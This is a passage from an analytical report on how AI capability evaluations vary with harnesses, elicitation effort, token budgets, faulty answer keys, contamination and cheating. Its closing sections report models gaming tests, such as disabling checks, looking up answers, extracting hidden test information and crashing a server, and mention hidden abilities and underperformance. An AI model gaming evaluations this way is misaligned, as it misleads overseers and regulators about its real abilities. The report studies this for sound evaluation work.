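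The two harnesses differ in what information they carry over between moves. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own system, which also keeps the model's private reasoning and summarises the older parts of the conversation when it gets too long, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained why this matters. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8% on the official test. The company's researchers read the logs and found that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes on them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

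OpenAI ran Sol on the public games with retained reasoning and compaction switched on. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only about a sixth as much text. This also explains why Astra's better scores cost less, because a model that retains its plan doesn't have to work it out again.

Reasoning effort changed Astra's score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness but by only about 3 with the Provider Adapter, so a regulator could not convert one kind of score into the other by adding a constant. The small differences among the Provider Adapter scores mean little because ARC Prize uses a single run. A threshold anywhere between 63% and 99% would have produced opposite verdicts on the same model on the same day, depending on the harness.

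ARC Prize chose an austere setup because it wants to measure the model, not the ingenuity of the people who build tools around it. In an earlier test, described in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-tailored scaffold, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. This concern about tailored tools does not apply to the Provider Adapter, because retained reasoning and compaction are general features that contain no knowledge of the games.

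A shared setup can also favor one model over another. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the dispute in July was about whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model with an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If so, the nominally identical setup would have put OpenAI's model at a disadvantage. A drawback of the Provider Adapter is that ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning that OpenAI's system carries from one move to the next.

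ARC Prize now uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal interface, and the other harness to measure how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. The higher score, from the other harness, is the better guide for a regulator who wants to know what people could do with Astra, since customers can use those features too. The Standard harness is safer for comparing developers, provided that it gives every model the same chance.

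ARC Prize has promised to publish both scores with clear labels, much as the largest American banks must calculate their capital ratios with and without most internal models. But labels are easily lost. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage did the same. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement. Even ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in one column that does not name the harness.

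### Independent reruns of developers' scores

On a simpler test, independent evaluators get nearly the same scores as developers. Epoch AI ran one leading model from each of eight developers on GPQA-Diamond and compared the results with the published scores.

| Model | Published score, % | Epoch AI's score, % | Epoch AI's standard error | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
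| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

Every published score is within one standard error of Epoch AI's, and Epoch AI concludes that developers rarely overstate their results systematically. But its statistical test is too easy to pass, because the standard errors include noise from the choice of questions. That noise cannot explain a difference between two testers who ask the same 198 questions. The size of the differences is better evidence, and all are under three points.

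Developers' own scores may still be biased slightly upward. Seven developers reported scores that were on average 1.1 points above Epoch AI's, and six of the seven were higher. If each side were equally likely to get the higher score, six or more of the developers' seven scores would be higher about one time in sixteen. These figures exclude Mistral, which did not publish a score of its own, so Epoch AI used one from another evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. A bias of one point would hardly matter for most purposes, and it could come from honest differences in settings.

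Scores did not always agree this closely. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it claimed 65% on the same benchmark, but Epoch AI measured an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI suspects that different settings caused the gap, but it could not identify them because those who publish scores often do not report their prompt and temperature.

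Close agreement between reruns of GPQA-Diamond is weak evidence that tests of agents are reproducible. The benchmark needs no tools, container or memory of earlier moves, so a second tester has few opportunities to do anything differently. The agreement is good news for regulators who rely on question-and-answer tests, but many of the abilities that worry them most, such as carrying out a cyberattack, require agents.

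### Do rankings survive when levels do not?

To see which effects of a setup can upset a ranking, it helps to break a score into parts:

score = model's ability + effect of the setup + effect of the pairing

The last term describes how well a particular model suits a particular setup. When one laboratory tests models A and B in the same way, the general effect of the setup cancels out, but this term does not. Even if A is more able, B will score higher when its advantage from suiting the setup is larger than A's advantage in ability.

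In several of the experiments, the effect of a setup depended on the model being tested. Preliminary measurements by METR suggest that Claude Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 does better with Triframe, so using only one of these scaffolds would favour one of the models. In Anthropic's experiment, a tight memory limit lowered scores only for models that begin by installing large packages. Faults at hosting companies mainly affect open models, especially new ones. When Singapore and South Korea tested the same three agents, the model that completed the most of Singapore's tasks in one country's environment completed the fewest in the other's.

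The ranking of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 may also depend on the setup. Under ARC Prize's conditions in July 2026, Opus 5 scored 30.2% and Sol scored 7.8%. With OpenAI's two settings, Sol reached 38.3%, which The Decoder reported as a claim to have beaten Opus 5. But Sol's 38.3% came from the public games, and Opus 5's score came from the secret ones. ARC Prize says the public games are harder, yet with the official harness Sol scored higher on them than on the secret games, so there is no obvious way to adjust for the difference. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) also says that the foundation had time to test Opus 5 at only one level of reasoning effort. Settling the order would require running both models on the same games, each with the memory features its developer provides.

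Broad rankings are sturdier. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the models they have in common. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n models without ties, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field, such as mathematics or programming, and 0.68 for those in different fields. The scores come from Epoch AI's runs and from outside sources with many different setups. Correlations this high would be very unlikely if differences in setup made the rankings random.

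But two benchmarks can be highly correlated and still disagree on the models a regulator cares about. Suppose a developer releases one model a year for five years, each much better than the last except that the two newest are close. Both benchmarks rank the first three models the same way, but they put the two newest in opposite order. The sum of d² is 2, so ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, even though the benchmarks differ on which model is now the best.

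Epoch AI itself warns of this effect. Its data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Benchmarks that cover only a short period may well rank some models differently. Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common, which makes their individual correlations very uncertain.

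ARC-AGI-3 scores no longer distinguish the leading models. By late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between 97% and 100%, and a one- or two-point gap from a single run could easily be due to chance.

A regulator ranking two closely matched models could run both in several scaffolds, including each developer's own, and publish a ranking only if it holds in most of them, otherwise reporting a tie. This would multiply the cost of a test, which for Astra was already between $17,000 and $50,000 per run.

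## How much effort testers put into drawing out a model's ability

A model may score low on a test because it lacks the ability or because the tester gave up too early. When three institutes tested Llama, the US team spent extra time on the instructions it gave the model for the reading test and got a score more than nine points above the UK's. A reading score has few consequences, but in a test of hacking, a regulator has to expect attackers to try another prompt when the first one fails, add tools and pay for more computing time. A risk assessment therefore has to estimate what the model could do after such efforts.

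UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common ways to draw out a model's ability. A tester can prompt the model to plan or split up the task, give it a command line, generate several answers and keep the best, build a scaffold, or have several copies criticise each other. The institute cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power would have.

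Solving a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might succeed with different prompts, better tools or a larger budget. A developer's result is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability, as *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) puts it, and an outsider with a better scaffold or more computing power can exceed it. Chance, leaked questions or a lenient grader can still push a score above the model's real ability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that a model's behaviour gives no upper bound on its ability unless the model cooperates. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* is less categorical and calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

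A regulator doesn't always need to know the most a model can do. UK AISI points out that attackers differ in their skill with models, knowledge of the subject and computing resources, so a test of what an amateur could achieve needs less effort than a test of what an intelligence service could. Developers do not always say which attackers' efforts they are trying to match. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' safety policies, gave one policy 50% on this point. That policy listed methods such as further training and tools but did not connect them to what attackers might do.

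### An elicitation procedure

Suppose an institute has 200 questions about computer security. Under UK AISI's protocol, it first establishes a baseline against which to measure later improvements, such as the model's score with a plain prompt. It also decides how to analyse the results and runs a small pilot study.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends splitting the questions into three non-overlapping sets. The *exploratory set* has two to five questions, and the tester reads the model's answers to look for obvious problems, such as refusals or misunderstood instructions. The *tuning set*, typically 70 to 80% of the questions, is for trying out prompts and settings. The *evaluation set*, the remaining 20 to 30%, stays unseen until the tester has chosen the final settings, and only its results count.

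Throughout, the tester records each change, the reason for it and its effect, including discarded settings. UK AISI wants its researchers to report failed ideas too, so colleagues don't repeat them. The record also lets outsiders see how many times the tester tried to improve the prompt before reporting a low score. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, asks testers to explain how they separated their data and controlled for differences in effort.

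Holding questions back makes the score less precise. If the model's true rate is 60%, the standard error is 3.5 points on all 200 questions but 7.2 points on 46. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more, so a tester with thousands of questions can score most of them. But Cybench has only 40 hacking tasks, so an evaluation set of 20 to 30% would contain 8 to 12.

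METR's (2024) guidelines for testing agents also use a separate development set but allow some corrections during the final test. A failure is "spurious" if somebody could easily fix it, such as one caused by a broken tool. In that case, the tester may repair the problem and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. Testers try to reduce real failures beforehand on the development set and do not correct those that remain in the final test.

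In its *Autonomy Evals Guide*, METR hopes that a small, experienced team could manage this within a month, but acknowledges that the result can be wrong in either direction. The score is too high if testers excuse a real failure and too low if they overlook an easily fixable weakness. Two teams could follow these guidelines, read the same transcripts and still report different scores because they excused different failures.

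### Tuning on the scored questions

The Network considers tuning on the questions used for the final score one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 50 questions and reports the best result. Suppose also that all the prompts are equally good, and the model's true rate is 60% with each of them. The expected best score is approximately

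p + c × √((1 − r) × p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the true rate, n is the number of questions, and r is the correlation between the scores of two prompts, which is positive because every prompt is tested on the same easy and hard questions. The factor c depends on how many prompts the tester tries, and is 1.87 for 20 prompts and 2.51 for 100. If r is 0.5, the best of 20 prompts scores about 69%, and the best of 100 about 72%. On fresh questions, the prompt that scored best would average 60% again.

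With 1,000 questions, the same search through 20 prompts would add only about two points. But language models can now generate and test prompts automatically, so a tester can easily try far more than 20. A tester who reads the failed questions and writes hints for them into the prompt can inflate the score even more.

For a regulator worried about a dangerous ability, an inflated score is a cautious estimate. But it is useless for comparing models unless the tester tried equally hard to draw out every model's ability.

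### Fifty million tokens

Early agents gained little from long runs because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. Testers therefore capped the tokens or steps an agent could use and assumed that a higher cap would hardly change the score. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that this assumption no longer held for hacking tests. UK AISI worked with Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, and each ran part of its own private test set on models released before and during November 2025. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both condensed older parts of the transcript so that agents could keep track of long attempts.

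Larger token budgets raised the success rates of both older and newer models, and the newer ones gained more. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times the usual limits. They solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The samples were large enough to show that the budget matters, but too small to estimate each model's success rate precisely. The two testers also could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

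UK AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points:

success rate at B = success rate at B₀ + g × log₂(B / B₀)

The institute describes a hypothetical model that succeeds in 5% of attempts with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The number of tokens rises 25-fold, or 4.6 doublings, so g is about 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 points after that another 100 million.

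An attempt at UK AISI's limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which almost any attacker could afford. At $10 each, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600 per model. Repeating this with 20 settings at the same limit would cost $71,000, so combining thorough tuning with large budgets is expensive.

Irregular proposes to choose budgets by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose 100 attempts at $1 each produce 2 successes, 100 at $5 produce 25, and 100 at $20 produce 40. The cost per success is $50, $20 and $50, so the $5 budget is the most economical. But a well-funded attacker might be willing to pay $50 for a successful break-in. A regulator who tested only at $5 per attempt would report a success rate of 25% for a model that can reach 40%.

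### Whether scores level off

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended this work at UK AISI to other subjects. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks with very large inference budgets, and added existing data from two hacking tests. One has 71 short tasks in which the agent must find a hidden piece of text, and the other, The Last Ones, is a single simulated attack with 32 steps.

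In the table, the usual budget is the upper end of what published tests allow, partly estimated from limits on time or turns. The fourth column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget that produced it, log₁₀(largest / usual), so that the gains can be compared. McFadyen and colleagues count a model as still improving if, at the largest budget, its score was rising by at least one point per tenfold increase in budget.

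| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Largest budget, tokens | Gain per tenfold increase, points | Total gain, points | Models still improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 12 | 11.7 | Mostly newer ones |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 9 | 1.3 | All 6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 6 | 11.9 | 1 or 2 of 6 |
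| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 1 | 0.3 | Some |
| HealthBench Hard (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.1 | 0.3 | None |
| UK AISI's short hacking tasks | – | 50 million | – | – | All 10 |
| The Last Ones (hacking) | – | 100 million | – | – | 3 of 5 |

The extra gain on Terminal-Bench, which McFadyen and colleagues describe as limited, came with a budget increase of only about a third. Scores were rising faster per tenfold increase in budget on Terminal-Bench than on Humanity's Last Exam. These rates are rough, because FrontierMath's is based on 12 problems and the gains differed widely between models.

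Some of the improvement came from letting the model submit up to 999 answers per attempt and counting the attempt as successful if any of them was right. In half of the attempts, the model was also told after each answer whether it was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added about 25 points with this feedback and 9 without. A hacker gets similar feedback because a break-in visibly succeeds or fails. Someone who asks a difficult chemistry question may not be able to tell which of a dozen answers is right, so a score based on the best of them overstates how much the model would help.

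A flat curve can be misleading too. To save money, the researchers had a judge model stop an attempt after at least three equivalent answers in a row. In runs without feedback, this rule ended more than nine in ten attempts on four of the five benchmarks. The tested model still had tokens left, which it might have put to use with a different scaffold.

In hacking tests, the strongest models may need still larger token budgets before their scores level off. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said of UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5 that performance was still rising after 100 million tokens, according to monkfrom.earth's *GPT-5.5 AISI Cyber Evaluation*. When performance is still rising, the score depends on where the tester stopped. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers about AI performance, argues that a claim about a model's ability, without the elicitation to support it, is really a claim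 about a testing configuration.

### The same settings for every model, or the best for each

Identical settings let other testers repeat the procedure and prevent differences in effort from affecting a comparison. For its series on hacking ability, UK AISI gave every model 2.5 million tokens per task and estimated each one's time horizon for an 80% success rate. When the institute later recalculated the horizons for larger budgets, the leading models' time horizon rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million, according to its paper *More compute, more capability*.

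The common limit affected some models more than others. Tasks that take a person longer generally take an agent more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. A human expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, and no model finished it with less than 30 million tokens. Newer models can do more of these long tasks, so a low limit reduces their scores more. For models released over the past year, UK AISI's estimated trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which shortens the estimated doubling time by more than a third.

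Giving every model the same small token budget can reverse the ranking that a larger budget would produce. Suppose model A scores 40% with 1 million tokens and gains two points each time the budget doubles, while model B scores 35% and gains five. B catches up at about 3 million tokens and leads by 12 points at 50 million. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range. They add that making scores comparable does not guarantee that testing has fully drawn out each model's ability.

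Testing each model with the settings that suit it best gives a better measure of what it can do, but the score then also depends on the tester. A developer usually has more time and deeper access than an outside team. If an expert team gets 70% from one model and a small institute gets 60% from another, the teams may account for the entire difference. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that tests of ability are now used almost everywhere but vary greatly in rigour. The Network leaves open whether testers with little money may use cheaper versions of a test.

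A compromise is to standardise the effort and let testers choose the settings. Each model would get, for example, 100 hours of an engineer's time, 50 trial configurations and the same computing budget. This avoids forcing one prompt on every model, but results from different institutes would still differ because an expert can achieve more in an hour than a beginner.

### Reporting both scores, or a curve

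A tester could report one score with shared settings and another with the best settings, as ARC Prize now does. The gap between them indicates how much the model gains from a tailored setup. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives only the second kind, the success rate with the strongest scaffold. If a tester picks the best scaffold using the same tasks it reports the score on, part of that scaffold's lead is luck, as with the best of 20 prompts. The top score also tends to rise as the tester tries more scaffolds, so the tester should report how many it tried alongside the score.

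UK AISI prefers a curve of score against budget. Producing the curve takes little more compute than measuring its highest point, because the tester can run every attempt with the largest budget and record when it first succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues built their curves this way. The curve's shape helps a regulator tell a weak model from a test that stopped too early. UK AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets", above which a model no longer solves harder tasks, and to predict results at large budgets from runs with smaller ones.

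A curve still describes only one scaffold and one way of spending the tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, models averaged 41.7% when the whole budget went to one long attempt, and 60.6% when it was split across ten shorter attempts and only one had to succeed. On FrontierMath, the same change added only about three points on average and lowered the scores of some of the newest models.

A rule with a threshold also has to specify the budget for the test. In UK AISI's example, where success rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, the model would cross a 20% threshold at about 14 million. If the rule fixes the budget in tokens, the test becomes less realistic as tokens get cheaper and attackers can afford more of them. If it fixes the budget in dollars, an unchanged model can cross the threshold after a price cut. A dollar budget follows the risk more closely but requires regular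 retesting.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* proposes that developers publish their results as lower bounds and disclose how they obtained them. The 2025 *Singapore Consensus* warns, however, that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a system could be too sensitive to share. A developer could instead give the complete record to an institute and publish only the budget, the number of settings tried and the curve. Outsiders would then have to trust the institute's judgement of the rest.

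### Who gains from weak elicitation

*The Elicitation Game*, a study of models with hidden abilities, notes that developers may have reasons to underperform on tests. A developer whose model is close to a danger threshold can get a low score without cheating, by setting a modest token limit and stopping at the first prompt that works reasonably well. Loan defaults eventually provide some check on a bank's optimistic estimates, but nothing comparable exposes a weak hacking test until somebody tries harder to draw out the model's ability.

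When the same developer advertises a model, it benefits from long runs, many attempts and carefully tuned prompts. Both incentives apply to hacking ability because security companies will pay for it. A regulator could compare the settings in a developer's launch material with those in its safety report. If the developer gave its model ten times as many tokens for the advertised score, it should have to explain why.

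Developers sometimes choose a classification that places more demands on them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* says the company decided to treat the reasoning version of GPT-5 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which calls for stronger safeguards. Outsiders may also suspect developers of exaggerating a model's ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen benchmarks to check how large an advance Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was. The model scored about seven months ahead of the trend, which supports the view that the advance was real.

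A regulator can treat high and low scores differently. A verified high score on a dangerous task shows that the model has the ability, regardless of who ran the test or why. A low score from someone who benefits from it needs evidence that the testers tried hard to raise it, such as a record of the settings they tried, a curve showing that more effort stopped improving the score, and an outside team's failure to do better.

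### Two verdicts on GPT-5

Outside testers reached very different conclusions about GPT-5's hacking ability in August 2025. Irregular, which tested the model with OpenAI, found it smarter than earlier models but not yet a dependable tool for attacks (*Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities*). XBOW (2025), which sells automated security testing, put GPT-5 into its own system, where a coordinator directs a team of agents, ranks their leads and tracks what they have learned about the target. XBOW said this brought out high-end abilities that had not been apparent in isolated tests.

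Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, describes an XBOW chart in which GPT-5 scored about 85% on an internal benchmark and Claude Opus 4.1, the best earlier model, scored just under 60%. XBOW has a commercial interest in showing how much its system adds, and outsiders cannot check a private benchmark. Irregular and XBOW also used different tasks, so comparing their results does not show how much XBOW's system improved GPT-5. To measure that, XBOW would have to run GPT-5 on the same tasks with a simple scaffold. The chart does suggest that GPT-5 was much better than earlier models within the same system.

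The chart also includes an "alloy", a setup that uses Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 on the same task. It scored about 55%, while Sonnet 4 alone scored 45% and Gemini 2.5 alone scored 32%. A regulator who tests one model at a time would miss abilities that appear only when an attacker combines two.

In a passage of the GPT-5 system card that XBOW quotes, OpenAI had already said that its results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability" and that better scaffolds or elicitation could raise them substantially. XBOW presented its work as a demonstration of this point. But a regulator cannot tell from this warning how much a better setup would raise the scores.

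Later tests can also change the assessment of a model already on the market. When Irregular evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it noted that the older GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe vulnerabilities, and concluded that the previous generation already had this ability. A regulator who classifies models at release should therefore expect to revise some classifications, even if the models don't change.

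## Faulty tasks, cheating and changes to the test

A tester can draw out everything a model is able to do and still record a failure, because the test itself may be wrong. Every test has some form of answer key, such as the correct number for a mathematics problem or the automatic checks that a repaired program has to pass. Suppose the key rejects every correct answer on a share e of the items. A model that can really solve a share p of the tasks then scores about

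score = p × (1 − e)

If a model can solve 80% of the items but the answer key rejects correct answers on 30% of them, the model scores 56%, assuming the faulty items are as hard as the others. Even a perfect model could not score more than 70%. A key can also accept wrong answers, which raises the score.

### Three audits of answer keys

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 programming tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 49 of the faulty tasks, the tests required details that the task description did not specify. One test, for example, calls a new function by a name that is not in the description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for work outside the task description.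 For example, one description covers a single bug, but the tests also check the repair of two others.

The 82 faulty tasks are 59.4% of the 138 that OpenAI audited, but 16.4% of the full set of 500. OpenAI picked the 138 because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs, and tasks with impossible tests were bound to be among them. The 16.4% is a minimum, since the engineers did not review the other 362 tasks. o3 regularly passed those, so their tests must accept some solutions, but they may also accept wrong ones, which an audit of failures cannot detect.

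OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks, but withdrew the advice after auditing that benchmark as well (OpenAI, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and only those received a closer review. One review, by AI agents with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Another, by five engineers per task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% therefore leaves out any faults the filter missed. OpenAI also reports no comparison with unflagged tasks, so it is unclear how readily the engineers call a task broken.

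An independent audit of the whole set, described in the online post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's figures are higher, and much of the difference may arise because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests let incomplete repairs pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the fault the engineers chose most often. The agents' share was 4.1%. Without those tasks, OpenAI's two figures fall to about 25% and 23%.

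Epoch AI reviewed all of FrontierMath, a benchmark of mostly unpublished mathematics problems that can take a specialist hours or days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems by May 2026. A month later, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) that it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted these problems, so expert review had not been enough to prevent the errors. The 42% applies only to the old FrontierMath. Other mathematics benchmarks have different writers and checks, so their error rates could be higher or lower.

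backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of AI news, reports that the correction raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. With an error rate of 43%, a model that can solve 80% of the problems would score about 46% on the old version. A rule with a threshold of 50% would have missed it.

### Test questions in the training data

The scores on SWE-Bench Pro look too high for a benchmark with so many faults. The best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about a quarter of the tasks were unsolvable, no model could have scored above 77%. Models must therefore pass some tests that require unstated details, either by guessing those details or by already knowing the answer. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI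 finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Contamination means that test items, their solutions or close copies were in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified is prone to this because its tasks come from public software projects. OpenAI checked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the official repair or exact wording from the description. Gemini 3 Flash once did so when given only the task's identification number. Because GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them, OpenAI used a judge model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

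This experiment does not measure how much contamination raised the scores, but GPT-5.2's results give a rough indication. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If memory explains all of them, it added 6.2 percentage points to the model's score, slightly more than the best published score had gained in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). The true effect could be smaller, because the model may have guessed some of the missing details, or larger, because memory may also have helped it on ordinary tasks.

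Close copies of test items are harder to detect. *How to game the METR plot*, another online post, points out that METR's time horizons for the leading models of 2025 depended heavily on 14 tasks that take a person one to four hours. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could train a model on similar tasks, perhaps unintentionally, and raise its score without seeing a test item.

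Private test sets keep the items out of the training data, as does NIST's voluntary programme with unseen data. But writing and grading them is expensive. OpenAI says that its GDPval benchmark, for which experts write tasks and trained reviewers grade the results, takes a lot of resources. Outsiders also cannot look for errors in private items, as they can in published ones. A reader of FrontierMath's first published example found a meaningless formula in it, and the problem's author confirmed the mistake in a discussion of *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. A developer may still have access to a private test set. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

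Comparing scores on public and private items can reveal contamination, but the result may be ambiguous. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), most models' time horizons changed by only 5 to 10% when METR left those tasks out, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorised answers in simple checks. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks, a type of work the model generally does well. METR suspects that the drop reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

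### Cheating

A model can also get a passing score without doing the task. CAISI, an institute within NIST, calls this cheating if the model exploits a gap between what the task should measure and how the tester built it. The model may find an existing solution or exploit a weakness in the grading. CAISI's definition doesn't depend on whether the model "knew" it was breaking a rule, because the score is misleading either way.

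CAISI used AI reviewers to search its old test transcripts and found that models had looked up answers on the internet, disabled checks in programming tasks, and crashed a server instead of exploiting the weakness being tested. At least 0.1 to 4.8% of attempts succeeded this way, depending on the benchmark and the kind of cheating. A rate of 0.1% would hardly matter, but 4.8% could reverse a ranking, and a model that follows the rules would be at a disadvantage.

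Sometimes the rules are unclear. CAISI had run SWE-bench Verified with internet access. According to NIST, it learned from transcripts posted by other testers, not from the benchmark's documentation, that they had run it without. One of CAISI's own hacking tests prohibited models from looking up further details of a vulnerability, but CAISI thought it reasonable for a model to download and inspect the software's source code, and has since rewritten the rule. It now runs programming tests offline and lets models in hacking tests install software and visit approved sites. Such decisions can affect scores. Scale AI, another evaluator, found that blocking one website that hosts many benchmarks reduced performance by about 15%, according to NIST.

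UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked for cheating tried to cheat in some of the hacking tests. More capable models did not consistently cheat more. Asking models about their cheating afterwards was unreliable, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. UK AISI therefore has people read transcripts before it publishes a score. A tester who reads fewer transcripts may miss cheating and publish a higher score for the same model.

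### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with its ReAct scaffold. The model sometimes extracted information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
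|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | – |

The model, tasks and attempts were the same in each case. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

The time horizon is so sensitive because of how METR calculates it. METR fits a curve to the success rates on tasks of different lengths:

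p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. Solving for h gives

h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

METR estimates a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which implies a β of about 0.6. The exponent 1/β is then about 1.7, so the horizon changes by a larger factor than the odds of success.

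Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks. It solves 45 honestly, cheats on 40 and fails 15. The success rate is 45% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if the tester leaves those attempts out, and 85% if cheating counts as success. With β at 0.6, the time horizons are 11, 100 and 290 hours respectively. With a steeper curve, where β is 1, they would be 13, 48 and 91 hours. METR's calculation uses tasks of many lengths and re-estimates β each time, but the exponent has the same effect.

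The other reason is a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. A few changed verdicts can therefore move the upper end of the curve a long way. If the curve reaches 50% beyond 30 hours, there is no data to confirm or contradict the result. Leaving out the cheating attempts made the shortage worse because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks.

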